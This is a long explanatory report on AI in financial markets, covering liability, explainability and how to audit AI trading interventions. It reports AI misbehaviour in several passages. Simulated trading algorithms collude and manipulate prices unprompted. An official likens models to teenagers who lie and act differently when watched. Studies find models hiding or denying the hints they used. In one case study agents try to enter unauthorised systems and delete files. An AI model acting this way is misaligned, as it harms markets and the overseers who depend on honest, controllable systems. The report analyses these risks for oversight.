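Experiments give some support to the worry that private AI systems will coordinate without being told to. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji built a simulated market in which reinforcement learning algorithms acted as speculators with information about an asset's value (described in Goldstein 2026, *AI Trading in Financial Markets*). The other participants were a market maker, traders who bought and sold at random, and long-term investors who did not respond to the information.

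The algorithms used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how much profit to expect from each action in each market condition. After each trade, the algorithm updates its estimate. In simplified form:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest result

The weight α determines how much the latest result counts. Suppose an algorithm's estimated profit from trading aggressively is £10, and it then loses £50. If α is 0.2, the new estimate is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −£2, so aggressive trading now ranks below a cautious trade with an estimated profit of £5. The algorithms also try fewer new actions as they gain experience, so this one might never trade aggressively again, even if the loss was just bad luck.

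The researchers compared the algorithms' profits with those of speculators who compete fully, cutting each other's profits by trading aggressively, and with those of a perfect cartel, whose members trade less aggressively. The algorithms earned more than competing speculators would when there was little or a lot of random trading, but not when there was a moderate amount. In some conditions, their profits came close to a perfect cartel's, according to Hall's 2024 summary.

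When noise was low, the algorithms learned to punish one another. If one traded too aggressively, the price moved past a certain level and the others traded aggressively too, so each learned that it earned more by holding back. When noise was high, the algorithms held back because early losses had taught them to avoid aggressive trading, as in the example. The researchers call this "artificial stupidity". Both kinds of collusion made the market less liquid and its prices less informative.

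In a second set of experiments, the researchers used algorithms that could plan ahead. When an asset's value rose, these algorithms bought together and pushed the price above that value. Other traders bought because the price was rising, and the algorithms profited by selling to them before it came back down. They did this without communicating or being told to manipulate the market.

Goldstein considers the results quite credible for real markets because algorithms, unlike human volunteers, do not know that they are in an experiment. But the simulated market may still differ from a real one. The algorithms could practise repeatedly in the same setting, whereas a financial crisis may happen only once before the rules and participants change, so the experiments are better evidence about everyday trading than about crises. They still matter for the strategic facility, because private systems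 that can learn to hold back together might also learn to exaggerate together. They matter less for the triggered facility, though algorithms that respond to price levels they set themselves could certainly learn to trade around a published one.

### Central banks' own simulations

In the 2024 speech, Hall used early results from Dou, Goldstein and Ji to imagine a trading network called Flo, which profits by predicting what other traders will do. Flo might learn that unstable markets offer the largest profits and start to amplify shocks. This tendency would stay hidden on ordinary days, so a central bank that tested Flo only in calm conditions could miss it. Hall proposed stress tests to reveal such behaviour and suggested training trading systems on regulators' rulebooks. Flo was a thought experiment, and Hall said nothing like it was visible in markets at the time.

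Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in *Principals and Agents*, a speech that the Bank of England lists as part of a quantitative finance workshop. Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). Business Quarter reports that the Financial Policy Committee's assessment that month covered agents in different institutions that interact or respond to similar information.

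Researchers have begun to test these concerns in simulations with language models. A European Central Bank paper found that trading algorithms based on language models and those based on Q-learning both amplify market distress, according to a summary by Central Banking. The DeepSeek agents described earlier either stopped trading or sold after a loss. This is something like the choice between staying and running, although the researchers had written the loss rule themselves.

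On 4 June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) launched Project Logos with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to build a shared test market (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). Researchers will put language model agents in charge of simulated investment portfolios and compare their decisions with those of agents that follow fixed rules. By controlling the conditions, they hope to find out what makes the agents act alike and whether stress amplifies the effect. The BIS's project outline also includes interventions that might change the agents' behaviour, and a strategic facility would have to predict similar effects. The BIS plans a proof-of-concept report but has not announced results. The findings may not carry over to a bank run, because the pressures on portfolio managers are different than those on a bank that must find cash before the end of the day.

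The Bank of England is also running its own simulations, focusing on herding, in which many systems buy or sell together. It described this work in a letter rejecting MPs' criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

Payment systems provide a more cautious test of AI that handles a bank's cash. Banks use these systems to send one another large sums throughout the day. A bank that pays too early may run short of cash, but waiting too long can hold up other banks that rely on its payments. *From prompts to payments* describes an AI agent that managed this cash in a simulation. The agent completed a series of tasks and passed unusual or possibly fraudulent instructions to a person. This is encouraging for routine payments, where a doubtful instruction can usually wait.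 But unusual conditions would most often arise for a strategic facility in a crisis, when waiting for a person could let the run begin.

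## Who answers for an AI intervention under existing rules

Under present rules, a trader who lost money because of an AI trading pause would probably recover nothing, although a regulator could still punish the exchange for careless preparation. Suppose the pension fund in the invented case sold 50,000 shares at $18.45, seconds before the pause. The fund complains that the pause came too late, since it would have received $67,500 more at the later price of $19.80. The trading firm complains that there was a pause at all, because it wanted to buy 50,000 shares at $18.30 and missed a gain of up to $75,000.

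To win damages, either trader would normally have to show that the exchange owed it a duty, broke that duty and so caused the loss. The firm would struggle to prove causation, because nobody knows whether the price would have reached $18.30 without the pause. Suing the developer would be harder, since neither trader has a contract with it and courts seldom award damages for purely financial loss between strangers. Most of these claims would fail before a judge asked why the system had acted.

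### A US exchange

US stock exchanges are private companies that also police their own markets. Courts give them absolute immunity from damages claims over their regulatory acts, because a government agency would otherwise do this work. In December 2003, Nasdaq halted trading in Corinthian Colleges after its share price fell suddenly, and later cancelled trades made during the fall. An investor sued over how Nasdaq had announced the cancellations. In *DL Capital Group v. Nasdaq* (2005), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case and refused to make an exception for alleged fraud. Immunity depends on what the exchange was doing, so it would probably also cover a trading pause chosen by an AI system.

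A claim about how an exchange built its system has a better chance of succeeding than one about its decision whether to halt trading. In May 2012 a design flaw in Nasdaq's software disrupted Facebook's first day of trading and left more than 30,000 orders stuck for over two hours. A federal judge ruled in 2013 that Nasdaq was immune from claims over its decision not to halt trading, but not from claims over how it had designed, tested and promoted the software. Nasdaq settled with investors for $26.5 million in 2015.

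The pension fund could therefore argue that the exchange had tested its pause system badly. It would need evidence beyond the fact that nobody can explain the system, especially if the SEC had approved it on those terms, as it did with Nasdaq's order type.

The SEC would not face these obstacles. Under Regulation SCI (systems compliance and integrity), adopted in 2014, exchanges must have written policies for testing and running their systems, review the systems every year and keep records. Systems that support trading halts are in the most critical category. If a system fails or breaks a rule, the exchange must generally tell the SEC immediately, send a written notice within 24 hours and correct the fault.

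But the standard in the regulation is compliance with securities law and the exchange's own rules. If the exchange's rule says only that the system may pause any share for up to 90 seconds, the pause at 10:41 complied with it, whatever the cause. If the system had based the pause on which member was losing money, it would have violated the ban on unfair discrimination, but the exchange would not have known it had anything to report.

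Intervening without a rule that allows it is riskier. In 2018 the New York Stock Exchange and two affiliates paid $14 million to settle SEC charges over several failures. One was that an affiliate had limited prices on 24 August 2015 when no rule in force allowed it to.

### An exchange in the EU or the UK

The EU's main law on trading, MiFID II, sets separate rules for trading firms and exchanges. A firm that trades by algorithm must test its software, keep records and have a kill function that can cancel all its unfilled orders at once. Its compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work. These duties apply to the trading firm in the invented case, but not to the exchange's pause system.

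Exchanges must have automatic mechanisms to halt or limit trading and keep them working throughout trading hours. They must test these mechanisms before use and periodically afterwards, monitor them continuously, record every change to their rules and parameters, and have a procedure for overriding the parameters manually. A neural network could meet most of these requirements if the exchange stored every version of it. The exchange would need a simple backup rule so that it could still halt trading automatically after switching off a faulty network.

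A 2024 amendment is harder to satisfy because it requires exchanges to publish the circumstances that lead to a trading halt and the principles they use to set the main parameters. An exchange whose system cannot be explained could publish the system's goal and limits, but could describe the circumstances only roughly.

Compensation depends on national law. Under German law, an exchange's management acts only in the public interest, which makes it hard for individual traders to claim that the exchange owed them anything. In the UK, a recognised exchange is not liable in damages for its regulatory functions unless it acted in bad faith or breached human rights law.

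Elliott, a hedge fund group, and Jane Street, a trading firm, tested the human rights exception after the London Metal Exchange cancelled nickel trades in March 2022. They claimed about $472 million in total for the loss of their trades. The High Court rejected the claims in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in 2024. The judges had evidence from the chief executive about what he knew and why he cancelled the trades. Nobody at an exchange could give such evidence about an individual AI pause, but that might not help a claimant. A network cannot act in bad faith, so the claimant would have to prove bad faith by the people who installed or ran it. The trading firm in the invented case would also have a weaker claim than Elliott because its order never became a trade.

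The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined the London Metal Exchange £9.2 million in March 2025 for weak controls during the price rise that preceded the suspension, not for its decision to cancel trades.

### Does the EU AI Act apply?

The AI Act's strictest ordinary duties, such as logging and human oversight, apply to systems it lists as high-risk. The financial systems on the list are those that score individuals' credit or price their life and health insurance. The list also includes safety components of "critical digital infrastructure", which means facilities such as data centres and internet exchange points. EU law puts trading venues in a different category of critical infrastructure, so the pause system is almost certainly not high-risk.

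These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions, but not those involving critical infrastructure. The trading firm would therefore have no right to an explanation even if the pause system were listed as critical infrastructure.

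Other EU liability rules add little. The new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, but it compensates only individuals and does not cover trading losses. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability directive that would sometimes have let courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output.

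### A named manager and "reasonable steps"

Since 2016 the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime has made senior bankers personally answerable for their part of the business, and it now also covers insurers and investment firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager, but they must prove that he or she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

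Exchanges are outside the main regime, although a 2023 law lets the government extend a version of it to them. An executive who ran the exchange's pause system might therefore answer mainly to its board, whereas one who ran a similar system at a bank could face a personal fine. The Bank of England voluntarily applies the regime's principles to its own senior staff.

A case about ordinary software suggests that regulators might expect managers to check what suppliers tell them about AI. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer system, which then failed. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not adequately checked the main supplier's assurances of readiness. The 81 percent of UK firms that rely mainly on suppliers'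 assurances about AI are taking a similar risk.

A manager does not have to understand every line of code to take reasonable steps. With an unreadable model, those steps would probably include testing it on past price falls, limiting the length of a pause and investigating odd results. The manager could be in trouble if the logs showed that the system had ignored a similar fall the week before and nobody had investigated. Choosing an unreadable model would also be hard to defend if a simple formula had performed almost as well in tests.

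No court has yet said how these steps apply to a system whose actions cannot be explained. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to clarify, by the end of the year, how much assurance it expects from senior managers who use AI. In October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and AI trials.

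### A central bank

Suppose a central bank's AI system lends to one bank at noon and refuses another, which fails that afternoon. The failed bank's shareholders would lose much more than the pension fund, but a central bank would be at least as hard to sue.

The Bank of England is immune from damages claims when it acts as a monetary authority, again unless it acts in bad faith or breaches human rights law. Bad faith is hard to prove. Creditors of BCCI, a bank that collapsed in 1991, accused the Bank of England of knowingly failing in its supervision, but abandoned the case in 2005 after 12 years. The shareholders could instead ask a court to review whether the refusal was lawful, but the bank would already have failed by the time the court ruled. English law also has no general duty to give reasons for official decisions, though fairness sometimes requires them.

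US courts usually judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time, so an agency generally cannot offer a better reason once someone sues. The Supreme Court set out this principle in *SEC v. Chenery* in 1943. An authority that could say only "the model chose this" would be in a weak position. But many claimants would never get a court to consider the authority's reasons, because US law bars damages claims over officials' policy choices and "the regulation of the monetary system".

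A shareholder lawsuit over the 2008 rescue of the insurer AIG shows how a claim for damages can fail because of what would have happened without the intervention. The Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion, and the government took almost 80 percent of the company. A judge ruled in 2015 that the Federal Reserve had no power to take the shares, but awarded the shareholders nothing because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and their shares would have been worthless. In 2017 an appeals court set aside the ruling that the Federal Reserve had exceeded its powers, because any such claim belonged to AIG and not to its shareholders.

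The European Central Bank (ECB) has the clearest duty to give reasons, because the EU treaties require them for legal acts. When the EU's Court of Justice upheld an ECB bond-buying plan in *Gauweiler* (2015), it allowed the bank broad discretion on technical questions but said the bank must examine the facts carefully and give adequate reasons. Germany's Constitutional Court was less deferential, ruling in May 2020 that the ECB had not shown it had weighed the economic side effects of another bond programme. The ECB then supplied documents on its reasoning, which satisfied the German parliament.

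The ECB could give reasons for creating an AI facility and for choosing its goal. Those reasons might be enough if courts treated each loan as a technical step in a lawful programme. They would be less convincing if the system could choose between lending, buying bonds and doing nothing.

Parliaments can ask about such choices without a lawsuit. On 14 July 2026, according to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), MPs questioned the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, and three other witnesses about its financial stability reports. Such a committee could press a governor on why the Bank had trusted the system and who had been able to stop it. It could not order compensation, and the governor would be no more able to explain the individual loan to MPs than to a court.

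### What supervisors accept when nobody can explain a model

Financial supervisors increasingly accept that some useful models cannot be fully explained. Most of their guidance is for banks and other financial firms, so it would not settle the lawsuit over the pause, but it indicates what they consider careful use.

*Managing explanations* (2025), by Fernando Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, comes from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements. It points out that existing rules on model risk often require explainability only indirectly, by requiring firms to understand and validate their models. Techniques for explaining a model after the fact can be unstable or misleading. The paper suggests that regulators could accept less explainability for better performance if the firm has adequate safeguards. For models that set a bank's required capital, it suggests restricting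 complex AI to certain risks or setting a minimum for the result. Such a minimum resembles the fixed bounds on Nasdaq's waiting times.

US bank regulators' 2011 guidance on model risk centred on "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the expertise and standing to get a model changed. In April 2026 the regulators replaced it with a version that excludes generative and agentic AI because these technologies are changing so fast.

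In the UK, the PRA's model risk principles have applied to large banks since 2024 and require a senior manager to take overall responsibility for model risk. The principles are not specific to any technology but deliberately include factors relevant to AI, and regulators intended to build on them in 2026, according to Financial Institutions News.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from major economies, consulted on AI practices in June 2026. In its draft, the FSB treated explainability as a matter of degree and as a means to accountability. A firm might accept a less explainable model for detecting fraud, where better predictions matter most, but want more explanation for decisions on credit or insurance. The FSB also conceded that even a model's developers may not understand how it turns particular inputs into outputs.

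For such models the FSB proposed compensating controls, including tighter limits on use, stress tests, closer checks of outputs and comparison with a rival model run on the same task. If these could not reduce the risk to a level the firm accepts, the firm should consider a more explainable system, even one that performs worse. Suppose a system that pauses trading for reasons no one can explain prevents 50 harmful falls a year, and a simple formula prevents 45. On the FSB's reasoning, the exchange could keep the unexplainable system only if its controls adequately reduced the risk of unexplained errors. The draft gives no method for weighing that risk against the five additional falls prevented, so the exchange would have to decide for itself.

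The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents banks, argued in its consultation response that authorities should not turn the practices and case studies into prescriptive rules (GFMA, 2026). The FSB published the final version on 15 October as 12 voluntary practices, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). This version kept the preference for explainable models where appropriate, with extra controls elsewhere, and added material on agentic AI, documentation and suppliers. In one case study, an insurer ran tests in which people manipulated AI agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files.

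The Bank of England and the FCA also run an AI Consortium, which began work in May 2025 and brings together specialists from finance, technology and academia. One of its four workshops, on generative AI, defined explainability by outcomes, namely whether people understand how decisions are made and whether the system behaves as intended. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June record that banks often class generative AI as high-risk under the PRA's principles, which makes it hard to match controls to the actual risk. The workshop proposed taking safeguards into account when classifying a system.

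A system whose decisions cannot be explained can more easily pass an outcomes-based test, at least in part. The exchange could show that its system usually pauses trading in disorderly falls and never for longer than 90 seconds, but not that the system should have paused trading at 10:41. The consortium's views are not official policy, and the Bank and the FCA planned to publish its final findings later in 2026.

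### Breeden's speech and the market-wide kill switch

In a speech to a central banking forum in Sintra, Portugal, on 30 June 2026, Breeden doubted whether people could approve everything agents do. She said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that more sophisticated accountability frameworks might be needed. Now Finance's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026) reports that Breeden compared AI models to teenagers, who lie about what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching, and said that a human must be responsible for the model. The senior managers regime can already hold executives responsible for decisions they never personally approved.

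Breeden also raised the possibility of a market-wide kill switch, which would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, but did not propose introducing one. It would go much further than the kill function that trading firms must already have, which cancels only one firm's orders. The Bank could use its simulations with the BIS and the Bundesbank to explore whether markets need a market-wide switch, or whether developers could instead build public policy goals into the agents.

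At the AI Consortium's February meeting, some members feared that kill switches could unintentionally disrupt critical functions, according to that month's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (Bank of England, 2026). Members also discussed whether agents might act too quickly for the usual process of alerting a manager and stopping the system. At the June meeting, members suggested testing AI systems in simulated crises where human approval was impractical.

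By the end of September, Bailey was calling for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). The Bank's Financial Policy Committee took a more general approach at its 19 November meeting. After recent incidents with misaligned agents, it stressed access controls, monitoring and rigorous testing, including by specialists such as the UK's AI Security Institute (Bank of England, 2026, *Financial Policy Committee Record*). Its discussion of AI did not include a decision on a market-wide kill switch.

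The committee also left open who should be liable, and who should pay compensation, when an automated transaction goes wrong. Business Quarter reports that the committee raised these questions about agents acting for consumers. Financial firms will also need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. Even if an exchange established all three for the pause at 10:41, the pension fund would still have no claim to its $67,500.

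## How to audit an intervention without an explanation

An auditor who cannot learn why a system acted can still check whether it stayed within its limits, whether it treats traders alike and, if it acts often enough, whether it helps on average. The exchange has to prepare for most of these checks before the system's first live decision, because nobody can later recover inputs that weren't saved or find out what an untested alternative would have done.

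### Fix the goal before seeing any results

Suppose the exchange in the invented case starts again and sets up its pause system so that it can be audited. It first writes down the permitted actions, such as pausing one share for up to 90 seconds, and how it will measure success. It might use the gap between the prices of trades in the ten minutes after a sharp fall and the share's price an hour later. A smaller gap means fewer people traded at prices that soon looked wrong. On a $20 share, a gap of 10 basis points is 2 cents.

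The system also needs a numerical goal to learn from. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) says firms should review that goal as strictly as any other risk policy. If the exchange rewarded the system whenever a price recovered after a pause, the system might learn to pause trading only during falls that were about to reverse anyway.

The exchange should also send the regulator its plan for analysing the results, because analysts' choices can change what they find. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, used AI agents to recheck 324 papers that drew on 13 natural experiments. The median paper involved 26 choices, such as which companies to include and how to define the outcome. When the agents varied these choices within defensible limits, on average only 25 percent of the estimates kept the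 published direction and passed a fairly lenient statistical test. In 16 percent of the papers that claimed an effect, a single choice decided the result. Some of this fragility may come from the agents' use of substitute data, and a true effect may fail some checks. Still, an exchange that chose its analysis after seeing the results could probably find one that made its intervention look good.

Next, the system runs beside the live market without affecting it. For several months it receives real orders and records each pause it would have imposed. The exchange learns how often the system would act, whether it would break its limits and how often a simple formula would have made the same choice. But the test doesn't show whether the pauses would have helped, because traders never experienced them.

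### Replay the decision, then change the inputs

Once the system is live, the exchange stores every model version, every input in the order it arrived, any random numbers the system used and every output. Nasdaq agreed to keep its past models in this way. The exchange should also give the regulator a digital fingerprint of each version before using it. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the model file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

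The auditor can then replay the pause at 10:41. If the stored version gives the same instruction on the recorded inputs, the record is probably complete and nobody changed the decision by hand. If it doesn't, something is missing or somebody interfered. A successful replay does not show that the pause was a good idea.

Replay becomes more useful when the auditor changes the inputs. Suppose the regulator suspects that the system favours certain member firms. The auditor takes 1,000 past decisions, swaps the names of the firms that were losing money with those of firms that were not, and runs the system again. If 40 decisions change, the names affect the outcome, and the regulator has evidence of unfair treatment that it could not get from a single pause. If none change, the system might still recognise a firm by its habits, such as always trading in lots of 700 shares, so the auditor should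 swap those too.

Auditors should choose these tests in advance and report all of them, not just the one that makes the most sensible story. The altered inputs must also be realistic. A 7 percent fall in which no trader cancels a bid almost never happens, so the system's response to one reveals little about how it behaves in practice.

### Can the system explain itself?

If the exchange built its system on a language model, the auditor could also read the model's written reasoning. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that this reasoning contains real information but often leaves out what drove the decision.

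A common test is to slip a hint into a question and check whether the model reports using it. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) cites 2025 experiments in which models given the correct answer as a hint often made up a derivation without mentioning the hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes models that used a hint but denied seeing one. Models trained to reason at length seem to do better. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study that found the explanations of three such models substantially more faithful than those of ordinary models, though the study tested only one kind of hint.

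Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each written step mattered. They stopped a model after each step, had it finish the problem 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote in two almost identical steps that it might have made a mistake. One step made no difference, while the other uncovered a sign error and raised the chance of reaching the original answer from about 52 to 94 percent.

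AI judges that read the text were better than a crude baseline at finding the important steps, but still missed many of them. A specially trained judge did reasonably well when the model's answer was wrong but poorly when it was right, which is a problem for an exchange that wants to explain a trading pause that worked. The models tested were small and solved mathematics problems, so the results may not apply to the strongest current systems.

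A model's account of its reasoning is still useful as a lead. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes how to check such an account by changing the factors the model called decisive. If the system wrote that it paused trading because market makers had cancelled their bids, the auditor can restore the bids and replay the decision. If the system still pauses trading, the cancelled bids were not decisive. Researchers can also use this test as a training goal to make models' accounts more faithful. If the system wrote that it was protecting a particular member, the regulator should investigate, even though the account might be wrong.

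### Act on a random half of events

None of these tests shows what the market would have done without a pause. Currency researchers tried to estimate this by matching interventions with similar days, but an exchange can do better by randomly deciding whether to carry out each pause the system calls for. With enough events, the paused and unpaused groups will contain about the same share of falls that were going to reverse anyway, so the difference between their average outcomes measures the effect of the pauses.

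The number of events needed depends on how much outcomes vary, which the exchange can estimate from the months when the system ran without effect. Suppose their standard deviation is 40 basis points and the exchange wants to detect a gain of 10. It accepts a 5 percent risk of finding an effect that doesn't exist, and wants an 80 percent chance of finding a real one. These two choices give the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula:

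events per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 40² ÷ 10² = about 251

| Gain to detect | Events per group | Years needed at 200 events a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 basis points | 63 | 0.6 |
| 10 basis points | 251 | 2.5 |
| 5 basis points | 1,004 | 10 |

If the exchange is reluctant to leave half of all falls without a pause, it could let a simple published formula decide whether to pause trading in those cases. The trial would probably take longer, because the AI system's advantage over the formula is likely to be smaller than its advantage over doing nothing, and halving the advantage quadruples the number of events needed.

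A central bank could not run such a trial on crises. The typical OECD country has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43, according to figures that Danielsson and Uthemann cite. Even if all 38 OECD countries used the same system and pooled their results, they would need about 570 years to collect 502 crises.

The exchange should also measure the effect on each kind of trader, since a good average may hide a transfer from one group to another. The figures have to include orders that never traded, like the trading firm's order to buy at $18.30, or they will leave out the people whom a pause shuts out. But if the exchange tested 20 separate groups at the 5 percent level, it would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one effect by luck alone. It should name a few important groups in advance or require stronger evidence.

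### A clean record can hide a harmful system

Suppose a pause gains 10 basis points 99 percent of the time. In the other 1 percent, market makers take fright, the share reopens 20 percent lower and the loss is 2,000 basis points:

average result = 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 2,000 = −10.1 basis points

chance of no large loss in 99 uses = 0.99⁹⁹ = 37 percent

The system does harm on average, but it would have more than a one-in-three chance of looking like a complete success after 99 uses. Even a trial with 251 pauses would have an 8 percent chance of missing the problem. If large losses appeared, they would make the results so variable that the exchange would need roughly 3,400 events per group to measure an average effect of 10 basis points.

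After n uses without a failure, an auditor can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because at that rate a clean record would occur only about 5 percent of the time. Ninety-nine clean uses therefore rule out failure rates above about 3 percent, but not the 1 percent in the example. The system would break even at a failure rate of about 0.5 percent. Ruling out anything higher would take about 600 clean pauses, or six years in a trial with 100 pauses a year.

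Limiting the damage may be quicker than measuring how often it occurs. If a backup rule could hold the worst loss to 200 basis points, the same system would gain 7.9 basis points on average, even if it failed 1 percent of the time.

### What the formulas leave out

These calculations treat every event as separate evidence. But on 24 August 2015, one market shock produced most of the day's 1,278 halts, so they would have counted for far fewer than 1,278 independent tests. Suppose the exchange switches its system on or off for whole days, with ten events a day whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.3. The required number rises by a factor of:

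1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7

The trial then needs about 930 events per group and takes more than nine years. Randomizing each share separately avoids much of this problem, because both groups experience the same shocks. But paused and unpaused shares then trade at the same time and can affect each other.

Such spillovers distorted a real trial. Short sellers sell borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back for less, and the US uptick rule barred them from selling into a falling price. In 2005 the SEC suspended the rule for 1,000 stocks, roughly a third of a broad index. *Potential pilot problems* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2019) found that short sellers became more aggressive in those stocks and less aggressive in the others, probably because they switched between them. Comparing the two groups therefore overstated the effect of suspending the rule. When the SEC abolished the rule in 2007, short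 sellers became more aggressive even in the stocks that were already exempt, perhaps because they could now sell whole baskets of stocks more easily. As a result, the same comparison understated the effect of abolishing the rule.

A trading pause could have the same problem as the 2005 trial. Sellers who cannot trade the engineering company's shares may sell a rival's instead. If paused shares do 6 basis points better than they would have without the system, and unpaused shares do 4 basis points worse, the measured gain will be 10 basis points, but the average gain across both groups will be 1.

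Traders may also adapt to the trial. *The role of pilot studies in financial regulation* (Harris, Kahn and colleagues, 2026) points out that regulators cannot run blind trials as medical researchers do with placebos. A trader who expects a pause half the time may behave differently from one who expects it every time, so the results may change once the exchange uses the system for every event.

Retraining is a separate problem because, Aldridge and Krawciw argue, most controls in finance rely on a model staying the same between reviews. A system retrained every week would go through 130 versions in a two-and-a-half-year trial, with fewer than four events for each. The exchange could freeze the system during the trial, but it might go out of date. It could instead test the retraining method as a whole, but a bad version might then go unnoticed if the average result was good.

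The exchange can partly address this by running each new version on the same 1,000 past falls and investigating if many decisions change. Aldridge and Krawciw propose a more precise alarm, which they have demonstrated only on synthetic data. It tracks how closely a system's decisions follow the costs it faces, and an auditor can compute it exactly by replaying decisions, without seeing the model's internal numbers.

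### The tick size pilot

US regulators have run large randomised trials of ordinary trading rules. The best example concerns the tick size, the smallest step between quoted prices, which is normally one cent. Some people thought wider ticks would make trading smaller companies' shares more profitable and so attract market makers. After Congress told the SEC to study the matter, a two-year trial began in October 2016.

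Rosenblatt Securities' *Assessment of the Plan to Implement a Tick Size Pilot Program* (2018) describes the pilot's method and results. The exchanges sorted 2,399 stocks by company size, share price and trading volume. They randomly assigned 400 to each of three test groups, with a similar mix in each, and left the rest as a control group. Stocks in all three test groups had to be quoted in 5-cent steps. Most trades in the second and third groups also had to be in 5-cent steps, and the third group had limits on off-exchange trades at prices that merely matched the best public quote.

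| Change during the trial | Control | 5-cent quotes | 5-cent quotes and trades | Same, with off-exchange limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares on offer or bid for at the best price | +25% | +335% | +369% | +471% |
| Gap between bid and offer | +0.7% | +14% | +14% | +24% |
| Trades per day | +23% | −9% | −3% | +10% |
| Market makers' profit per share | +9% | +45% | +17% | +38% |

Daily trades rose by 10 percent under the strictest rules. Without the control group, that rise would have looked like a benefit of the rules, but trading in ordinary shares had risen by 23 percent.

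The results also depend heavily on the choice of measure. The number of shares available at the best price more than quadrupled, but partly because orders that had been spread over five prices were now combined at one. The first two test groups had little advantage over the control group when all orders within 5 or 10 cents of the best price were counted. Changes in cost also varied between shares. In the group with 5-cent quotes only, the gap between bid and offer nearly tripled for shares that previously had the narrowest gaps and fell by 17 percent for those with the widest.

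Market makers earned more, but their number per stock rose by about 3 percent in the first two test groups, as it did in the control group, and fell by 3 percent in the third test group. One firm made 62 percent of all market makers' profits, a concentration that an average would have hidden. Pachare and Rainer (2018), in *Does the Tick Size Affect Stock Prices?*, found that share prices did not react significantly when the exchanges announced which companies were in each group.

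### Calm periods, and the limits of the law

The results of the uptick rule trial generally supported abolishing the rule, and the SEC did so in July 2007, shortly before the financial crisis. In 2010 it introduced a narrower restriction that applies once a share has fallen 10 percent in a day. According to the SEC's *Amendments to Regulation SHO*, this restriction would have been triggered for about 1.3 percent of shares on an average day from 2004 to 2006, compared with 4 percent between April 2001 and September 2009. The trial had therefore run mostly in a calm market. Its findings may still have been right, since shares also fell steeply in countries that had kept similar restrictions, but it provided little evidence about the rule's effects in a crash. An exchange that tested its pause system in a quiet year would likewise learn little about how the system performs in a crash.

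US law also limits what the SEC can test. In 2018 it adopted a trial that would have restricted exchanges' fees or rebates for 1,460 randomly chosen stocks. In *New York Stock Exchange LLC v. SEC* (2020), a federal appeals court struck down the trial because the SEC had not identified a problem or proposed a solution. The court held that the SEC could not impose costly rules on part of the market "merely to secure information". It distinguished this from a trial run of a new regulation, and noted that Congress had ordered the study behind the tick size pilot. The SEC would therefore have a stronger legal case if it tested a pause system that it intended to adopt.

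Regulators and firms may favour trials for reasons other than learning from them. Harris and colleagues warn that both sometimes favour pilots with little scientific value. Citadel Securities' *Letter to the SEC on Appropriately Calibrating Tick Sizes and Access Fees* (2026) calls an existing rule on smaller ticks far too broad and proposes a two-year trial on 60 heavily traded shares instead. The design includes random assignment and a control group, but the trading firm has a stake in the outcome and each group would have only 30 shares.

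### Decide in advance when to switch it off

Before launch, the exchange should set the conditions for stopping the system, so that nobody has to negotiate them during a crash. Some can trigger a stop automatically, such as a pause longer than 90 seconds, too many shares pausing within an hour or the loss of an important input. A failed replay should also suspend the system until engineers find the cause.

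The exchange should wait longer before acting on average results. If it tested the results every month at the 5 percent level, its chance of a false alarm would grow with each test. It could instead schedule a few reviews and require stronger evidence at the early ones. But it should suspend the system after a single severe loss, even if the average still looks good, because a loss of 2,000 basis points cancels 200 gains of 10 basis points.

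Aldridge and Krawciw would also stop a system when signals inside the model indicate low confidence, rather than relying on the confidence the model reports. These signals could be wrong too, so they should supplement the fixed limits. The exchange should rehearse switching to its backup rule while markets are calm, since it is most likely to need that rule when prices are falling.

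## Arguments for and against permission

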